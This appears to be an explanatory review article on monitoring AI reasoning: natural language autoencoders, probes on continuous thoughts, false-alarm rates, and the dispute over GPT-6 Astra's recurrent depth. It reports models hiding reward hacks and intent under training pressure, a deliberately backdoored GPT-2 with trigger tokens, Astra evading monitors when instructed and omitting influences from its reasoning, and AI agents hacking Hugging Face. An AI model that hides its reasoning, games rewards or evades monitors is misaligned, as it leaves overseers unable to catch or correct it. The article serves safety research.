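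Li and colleagues did not test NLAs, which start as copies of the target and so share most of its knowledge. Some evidence suggests that NLAs can reveal information that is not in the prompt. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models given extra training to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's hidden states from those of the retrained model and gave the difference to a verbalizer. The verbalizer revealed the secret word for most of the models.

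### What a model can report and what others can say about it

Research on the "J-space" draws a similar distinction between what a model can report and what it uses. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of several Claude models, uses the Jacobian lens to find a direction in the hidden state for every token in the vocabulary. Moving the state along a token's direction makes the model, on average, more likely to say that token later. The J-space is the set of states that can be made by combining a small number of these directions, typically no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's hidden states.

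Although small, the J-space has a large effect on what the model says. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and replaced its representation of that item with that of another. Swapping only the part in the J-space, which held 6% to 7% of the variance, put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest. The J-space also affects reasoning. When the model had to say how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has, changing "spider" to "ant" in the J-space changed the answer from 8 to 6.

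The model also uses information outside the J-space. The researchers studied the task of breaking lines at a fixed width, for which Gurnee and colleagues had already traced how a model counts characters. When the model was only continuing a text, almost no numbers appeared in the J-space, and replacing every count in the forties with one in the sixties did not affect where it broke the line. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same replacement changed the model's answer from 46 to 65.

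The J-space contains what a model is disposed to output as single tokens, so the other 90% of a hidden state may still be describable in words. Gurnee and colleagues could put the count into words even when the model was using it but was not disposed to output it.

An experiment on Llama-3.3-70B supports this. A researcher split the representations of concepts such as "loneliness" into a part inside an approximate J-space and a part outside it, then added one part at a time to the model's states. The model named the concept 80% of the time when given the inside part and never when given the outside part. An NLA named it every time in both cases. The researcher had tried several boundaries for the J-space and chosen the one that gave the clearest result, so the percentages probably make the result look stronger than it is. The concepts also had simple names. When the same researcher tried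 the line-counting task, the NLA did not produce the count.

### What the unexplained variance means

If an NLA explains 0.7 of the variance, the other 0.3 may be unexplained for reasons other than the limits of English. The verbalizer may have run out of space or left out something it could have described. The reconstructor may have decoded a good description incorrectly. Some of the remainder may be noise that the target never uses. Scores were also still rising with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so part of what was unexplained at one point in training was explained later.

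The share of variance explained also doesn't measure how much the text correctly describes. The NLA with the false warm start explained 0.68 of the variance, though its text contained almost nothing true.

Variance also does not measure importance, as the last two numbers in the state for the turned L showed. The J-space accounts for little of the variance but strongly influences the model's answers. An unexplained 0.3 of the variance might therefore contain the fact an overseer most needs, or nothing of interest. To find out, researchers could put the rebuilt states back into the target. If an answer changed, and no description could prevent the change however much they improved the verbalizer and reconstructor, that would be some evidence that the state contains something English can't express.

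Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that some information may be "unverbalizable". For example, a model may be unable to describe a hidden trigger that sets off its bad behaviour, even though other tools can detect the trigger. The verbalizer would miss such a trigger, but a person who found it by other means could presumably write it down. The variance that NLAs leave unexplained is not clear evidence for or against the second premise, that natural language can express any content.

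### Reading continuous thoughts with an NLA

Each of these NLAs reads single states from one layer of an ordinary language model. The choice of layer can matter a great deal. In the audit of the Haiku model with a hidden motive, descriptions from a layer near the middle of the network mentioned the motive, while those from a later layer did not. No published study appears to have trained an NLA on Coconut, CODI or a looped model, although researchers have trained other decoders for continuous thoughts.

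The amount of computation might be manageable. An NLA writes about 500 tokens per state, which makes it impractical to read every token of a long conversation, but six continuous thoughts would take only about 3,000. Reading a looped model in full would take much more computation if it goes through its core 32 times for each token.

The warm start would be a bigger problem. Claude writes its notes from the text up to the chosen state, and that text is the same question for all six thoughts, so the verbalizer would learn to describe the question six times. Developers could use the steps of a written solution instead, but a continuous thought may not represent the step it replaced. If the notes were wrong, training on the rebuilding error might not correct what the verbalizer learned from them. After the warm start on false notes with Qwen, this training raised the share of true claims only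 from 0.08% to 0.7%.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worried that a verbalizer might copy out the target's input, which would help the reconstructor without revealing anything about the target's reasoning. They prevented complete copying by using passages longer than the 500 tokens allowed for a description, but a school arithmetic problem is much shorter. The verbalizer could repeat the problem and leave the reconstructor to work out as much of the hidden reasoning as it can.

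## What monitoring needs from a translation

Developers read a model's chain of thought mainly to catch it planning something it shouldn't do. If models do more of their reasoning in hidden states, overseers will need another way to catch this, and a translation is the obvious candidate. But written reasoning has an advantage over a translation because the model itself depends on the text.

### Text the model has to use

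The best-known case for reading models' reasoning is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), co-authored by some forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The paper distinguishes models that need to think in writing from models that merely tend to.

1. The most severe harms, such as sabotage or a model secretly copying itself out of its developer's control, probably require a lot of planning.
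2. A transformer can't fit a long chain of dependent steps into one pass, so it has to write down intermediate results.
3. It learned its words from human text, so what it writes usually means what a person would take it to mean.
4. Someone who reads the text will therefore see some of the reasoning behind such a plan.

The way these models are usually trained helps too, because developers reward the final answer and ignore the text that led to it. The model therefore gains nothing directly by making that text look innocent. Korbak and colleagues mention models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" while misbehaving. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), explains that the company hid its first reasoning model's chain of thought from users mainly to avoid pressure to make it look good.

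Deleting a sentence from a chain of thought changes the input to the model's next pass, and the model may fail if it needed that sentence. A model that garbles its chain of thought gets hard problems wrong, so training keeps the text usable, at least to the model. A translation made afterwards doesn't feed back into the model, so deleting it has no effect on the answer, and a verbalizer can be wrong about every hidden state without making the model's answers any worse.

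A developer could make the model depend on the translation by rebuilding each hidden state from the text and having the model continue from the rebuilt state. But that would turn the translation into a chain of thought, and the model would lose any information the text left out.

### When written reasoning misleads

Korbak and colleagues don't claim that written reasoning is a complete record. Some dangerous actions require little thought, especially once people routinely trust AI with high-stakes tasks. Models that can do more in a single pass need to write less. Even when a model has to write, the argument implies only that some of its reasoning appears in the text, and the incriminating part may be missing.

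Zvi Mowshowitz illustrates this last point in *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026). Someone plotting a revolution can write down train times and the price of eggs in a notebook that the secret police will read. These notes help with the plot but don't mention it. Similarly, a model can need written reasoning to do a task without writing anything that looks suspicious.

Training can also make models less honest in their written reasoning. OpenAI found in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) that penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour but taught models to hide their intent. Google later measured a similar effect in a small training run where the reward depended partly on the written reasoning, according to the Gemini 4 Argon safety card (quoted by Cheng, 2026, in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). The model failed to mention 11.2% of its reward hacks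 at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end, where a reward hack means exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Signs of hacking in its solutions increased by about a quarter, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the scorer, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

Hiding the reasoning from the scorer may not stop training from changing it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways training on outputs alone can affect the reasoning text. First, a model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may generalise to producing safe-looking reasoning. Second, because each token depends on earlier ones, safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer also reinforces the reasoning that came before it.

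The fourth premise of the argument for translatability, that the text reports what drove the answer, can therefore fail for a chain of thought as well as for a translation. But when a task is so hard that the model needs its chain of thought to solve it, an overseer has some reason to trust that text before testing anything. An overseer reading a translation has no such reason and must rely entirely on evidence about the translator.

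### How little a monitor has to know

Most monitors only have to answer a narrow question. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) calls a system more monitorable when an overseer can catch its misbehaviour more reliably. Whether a model is trying to deceive someone is a yes-or-no question, so the answer carries at most one bit. If only 1 run in 1,000 involves deception, the answer is almost always no and carries about 0.011 bits on average. By comparison, a single hidden state of 4,096 numbers can hold up to 65,536 bits.

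A monitor can therefore ignore nearly everything that a full translation would have to express. It doesn't even need a sentence. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p(deceptive | z) = σ(w · z + b)

Here z is the hidden state, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. For the smallest GPT-2, the probe consists of 769 numbers. The probe largely avoids the questions of whether English can express the state and how long the text would be, because the developer chose the words "deceptive" and "not deceptive" in advance. It still requires the state to represent the fact in question, as well as labelled examples of a kind of misbehaviour that the developer has already thought of.

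### Looking for bad intent in continuous thoughts

Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, tried this on a small GPT-2 that reasoned in continuous thoughts, like Coconut. Ramjee needed to know which thoughts were bad without being able to read them, and so trained the model to respond to two special trigger tokens, here called T and O.

The model was trained on 12,000 short stories about social situations, each with a moral and an immoral way to act. For each story, GPT-4o wrote five steps of moral reasoning and five of immoral reasoning. Continuous thoughts gradually replaced the written steps, as in Coconut's training. T was paired with immoral reasoning and O with permission to act on it, so the model was supposed to behave badly only when both were present. Ramjee calls the model "armed" if adding O would make it choose the immoral action. The last column of the table shows how often the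 trained model chose the moral action on 1,000 new stories. GPT-4o judged these choices, and its judgments matched the correct labels about 92% of the time.

| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Action in training | Moral actions in the test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | moral | moral | 94.2 |
| T | immoral | moral | 91.7 |
| O | moral | moral | 93.8 |
| T and O | immoral | immoral | 12.4 |

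Someone watching only the model's actions could hardly tell a prompt with T alone from a prompt with no trigger. Ramjee trained a separate probe on each of six continuous thoughts to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with O alone. The model acts differently in these two cases. Ramjee then tested whether the same probes could distinguish T alone from no trigger. The figures are percentages of correct classifications, and guessing would give 50%.

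| Continuous thought | Both triggers or O alone | T alone or no trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2 | 89.4 |
| 2 | 96.8 | 84.7 |
| 3 | 95.1 | 78.3 |
| 4 | 93.4 | 71.2 |
| 5 | 91.2 | 64.8 |
| 6 | 88.7 | 58.3 |

The probe on the first thought transferred well to new stories and to a case in which the model hid its bad reasoning. By the sixth thought, the probe was only slightly better than guessing. Ramjee interprets this as "plan then suppress", in which the model considers the immoral action early and then settles on the moral one. If so, an overseer should look at the first few thoughts.

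A simpler explanation is that the probe detects only a trace of the token T. Only one prompt in each comparison contains T, so detecting that trace would be enough to tell the prompts apart. The trace would plausibly be strongest in the first thought and fade in later ones. Including O in both training conditions stops the probe from relying on O, but not from relying on T. A useful control would be a third token that doesn't affect the model's reasoning. If a probe could detect that token just as easily, the scores would be weak evidence that the original probe detects immoral reasoning.

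The results also don't show that the continuous thoughts caused the bad behaviour. The model can still attend to the prompt when it writes its answer, so T and O could affect the answer directly. Aswal and colleagues found that GPT-2 trained with Coconut's method sometimes hardly uses its thoughts. One could test whether the thoughts caused the behaviour by inserting those from a run with T into a run with O alone and seeing whether the model chooses the immoral action.

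Ramjee acknowledges that the model was small, that bad intent might look different when nobody has deliberately trained it in, and that CODI and looped models might behave differently. But the experiment shows that a probe can separate two kinds of run that look almost the same from outside, without anyone translating the model's thoughts.

### Why most alarms would be false

A score of 89.4% sounds high, but its value depends on how common bad runs are. Take an imaginary reader of hidden states that catches 80% of bad runs and wrongly flags 4% of good ones, and suppose that 1 run in 1,000 is bad. In 100,000 runs, there are 100 bad ones, and the reader catches 80. It also flags 4% of the 99,900 good runs, which is 3,996. Then

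share of flags that are right = 80 / (80 + 3,996) ≈ 2%

If a person spent five minutes checking each flag, finding the 80 bad runs would take about 340 hours, and the other 20 would go unnoticed. The reader could wrongly flag only 80 of the 99,900 good runs, or 0.08%, if half of its flags were to be right. Ramjee's best probe would do worse than the imaginary reader under these conditions. If it made mistakes equally often on good and bad runs, fewer than 1% of its flags would be right.

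The same arithmetic applies to monitors that read a chain of thought. One of the scores OpenAI uses for them multiplies the share of bad runs the monitor catches by the share of good runs it does not flag. The imaginary reader would score 0.77 out of 1 (0.8 × 0.96) even though 98% of its flags are wrong, because the score does not depend on how rare bad runs are.

A monitor with many false alarms can still be useful. Korbak and colleagues point out that when it is easy to run the model again, the system can discard a suspicious action and ask for another. It could also pass flagged runs to a second reader. If the second reader had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, it would flag 64 of the 80 bad runs and about 160 of the 3,996 good ones, so 29% of the remaining flags would be right. But two verbalizers trained the same way would probably make many of the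 same mistakes.

Long runs make false alarms more likely for a reader that translates states one at a time. Suppose that a verbalizer mentions deception by mistake in only 1 description out of 10,000, which is far better than today's verbalizers do on ordinary details. If these mistakes are independent and the verbalizer describes 1,000 states from a run, the chance of at least one false mention is

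1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

An overseer could require several mentions before raising an alarm, but would then miss a plan that shows up in only one or two states.

### GPT-6 Astra and the dispute over its depth

On 1 September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, used recurrent depth to do more computation before writing each token. Ryan Greenblatt, whose worry about recurrence had prompted the original LessWrong exchange, wrote that this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

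Greenblatt thought that Astra's recurrence was probably limited and that the model still relied on written reasoning, though less than before. The greater concern was that a company that had built a model with some recurrence could add more, until the model did nearly all its reasoning in hidden states. Greenblatt had helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and said that the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought.

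Pachocki responded within hours that the depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" based on confused reporting. According to Hashim, Pachocki did not deny that Astra used recurrence.

Opaque serial depth, the measure from the first section, helps show how large a factor of two is. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's design, but the 80-layer model in that section had a depth of 6,880. Running all its layers twice would give 13,760, still below Redwood Research's ceiling of 17,000 for open-source models that reason in text. By this measure, Astra is far below a model that reasons for hours in continuous thoughts. Several early critics softened their views, including Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. He called the architecture "less bad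 than I assumed".

Others were still worried. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research had pointed out that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence massively. Alex Mallen argued that outsiders would find it harder to know whether OpenAI was being safe. Hashim reports that some researchers think no company should trade monitorability for performance at all, because even a small step weakens the norm against it.

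Pachocki and Greenblatt had both signed the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. It suggested that developers consider whether to proceed with a new architecture that lacks a monitorable chain of thought, and document their decision if they deploy the model. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) explains that under the European Union's code of practice, developers send the EU's AI Office the reports on monitorability that the paper requested.

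### What the tests of Astra found

We can't infer from a limit on depth how much a model can do within that depth. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes some direct measurements. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, measured how difficult a maths competition problem could be before Astra failed to solve it without writing any reasoning. The result is a "time horizon", the time a human would need to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. OpenAI and UK AISI also measured how often models could obey arbitrary instructions about their written reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters. OpenAI calls this ability controllability and wants it to be low, since a model that can shape its reasoning at will might also be able to disguise it.

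| Measure | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon without written reasoning (minutes) | – | 3.6 | 30.9 |
| Controllability, OpenAI's test (%) | 1.7 | 16.1 | 60.9 |
| Controllability, UK AISI's test (%) | – | 48 | 93 |

OpenAI's controllability figures cover chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, because longer ones are harder to control. In one example, models had to alternate capital and lowercase letters throughout their reasoning about a physics problem. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning on whether and how to comply, then failed to do so. Astra complied from the first word and still solved the problem correctly. Six months earlier, OpenAI had described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor".

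UK AISI warns that the 30.9-minute time horizon may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. Mowshowitz estimates that general progress alone would have produced a horizon of 5 to 9 minutes and suspects that something else also changed.

OpenAI also tested how well a monitor could detect specific facts about Astra's behaviour from its written reasoning. The monitor did worse than with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra's reasoning was shorter and less informative. Sometimes Astra wrote almost none. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of similar length, the gap largely closed in three sets of tests but remained in two others. In one of those two, which used health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning, though readable, left out this influence and gave what looked like an independent justification.

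When tests instructed models to avoid detection, Astra did so more often than its predecessor, but OpenAI found no evidence that it could conceal reasoning it needed to write down. This fits the distinction Korbak and colleagues made between a model's tendency to reason in writing and its need to. Astra's tendency has weakened and it needs written reasoning for fewer tasks, but monitors still work on the tasks that require it.

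A model's actions also provide evidence. OpenAI reported in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than watching only what a model does. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, however, they did better because Astra hid a violation less effectively, not because it was more open about it. In practice, OpenAI's monitors read both the reasoning and the actions.

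### Better prediction, fewer written steps

OpenAI says the decline was not mainly due to recurrence. Pachocki gives three other reasons in *An Alien Mind*. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise those messages, and this may affect the reasoning too. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Finally, better pretraining, in which models learn to predict ordinary text, lets them do more without written reasoning.

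In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of these causes, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) examined how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they control their chain of thought when they write one. They found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without written steps, and that some changes to the architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make models better at controlling their chain of thought. The researchers concluded that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

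Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave the N tokens of a passage the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three successive tokens in a text, its perplexity is 4, as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. Pretraining consists of lowering perplexity.

This might improve wordless reasoning because people often write down conclusions without the steps that led to them. To give "95" a high probability after "36 + 59 =", a model has to do the addition before it writes anything. The better it predicts such text, the more computation of this kind it must have learned to fit into a single pass.

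*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity consistently reason better without a chain of thought. Looped architectures can improve this reasoning further. draganover calls on all the leading developers to publish how perplexity relates to such reasoning in their own models, as OpenAI has done.

If this is right, a ban on recurrence would slow the loss of monitorability but not stop it, because better base models need to write less. But neither of OpenAI's two measurements tests monitorability itself. A model may still write out reasoning it could do silently, and it may never disguise its reasoning unless asked, even if it can. The trend is still hard to dismiss, because Astra also did worse when OpenAI tested monitors directly. Taylor and colleagues at UK AISI report that many of the properties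 that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### What developers could do

One response is to insist that advanced models reason in text. Tomek Korbak, who was at OpenAI when it released Astra, wrote that the day a leading company trains a large recurrent model that nobody can monitor would be one of the darkest in AI so far. He didn't think Astra was that model, but wanted companies to commit to never building one. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project asked Pachocki to help set an industry-wide standard. The argument for requiring text is that written reasoning has already exposed real misbehaviour, and Korbak sees no good substitute for it yet. A shared commitment would also mean that companies wouldn't lose out to competitors by holding back. Requiring text would reduce performance somewhat, and it would not stop models from doing more within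 each pass.

Developers might be able to make the text more useful as well. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, present a method that rewards a model when its chain of thought C is informative about its output Y. The quantity to increase is

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

which is the uncertainty about the output that reading the reasoning removes. The method requires no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to fool one. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways, and monitorability improved in all three. But the formula gives the same value if the model consistently swaps the meanings of two words, just as the rebuilding score for natural language autoencoders does. The reward alone therefore can't ensure that people will understand the text, and a text can also predict an answer without giving the real reason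 for it.

Another position is to allow a little recurrence and measure its effects, which is roughly what OpenAI is doing. It keeps the depth low, publishes tests of monitorability and promises that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new evidence that its models are aligned. This approach lets a developer use a more efficient design while checking whether monitoring still works, and it can detect a decline in monitorability from any cause, including better pretraining. But OpenAI hasn't said what the limit is, and Mowshowitz doubts that companies will keep the depth low if more depth works better. Outsiders also can't check claims such as "within a factor of two", which is why the policy writer Dean Ball called for independent experts to examine companies' architectures and report to the government and the public.

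A third possibility is to read the hidden states. Pachocki wants to combine this with reading chains of thought, by training monitors with direct access to the network's internals. Such monitors could cover reasoning that never appears in text, and a model that can control its words may not have the same control over its hidden states. But Ramjee's probe needed examples of the bad behaviour in advance, verbalizers' descriptions still contain made-up details, and when misbehaviour is rare, even a good monitor would raise mostly false alarms. Developers would also have to avoid training a model not to set off the monitor. If they penalised it whenever a probe detected deception, it might learn to deceive in ways the probe can't detect, much as OpenAI's models learned to hide their intent when training penalised their written thoughts.
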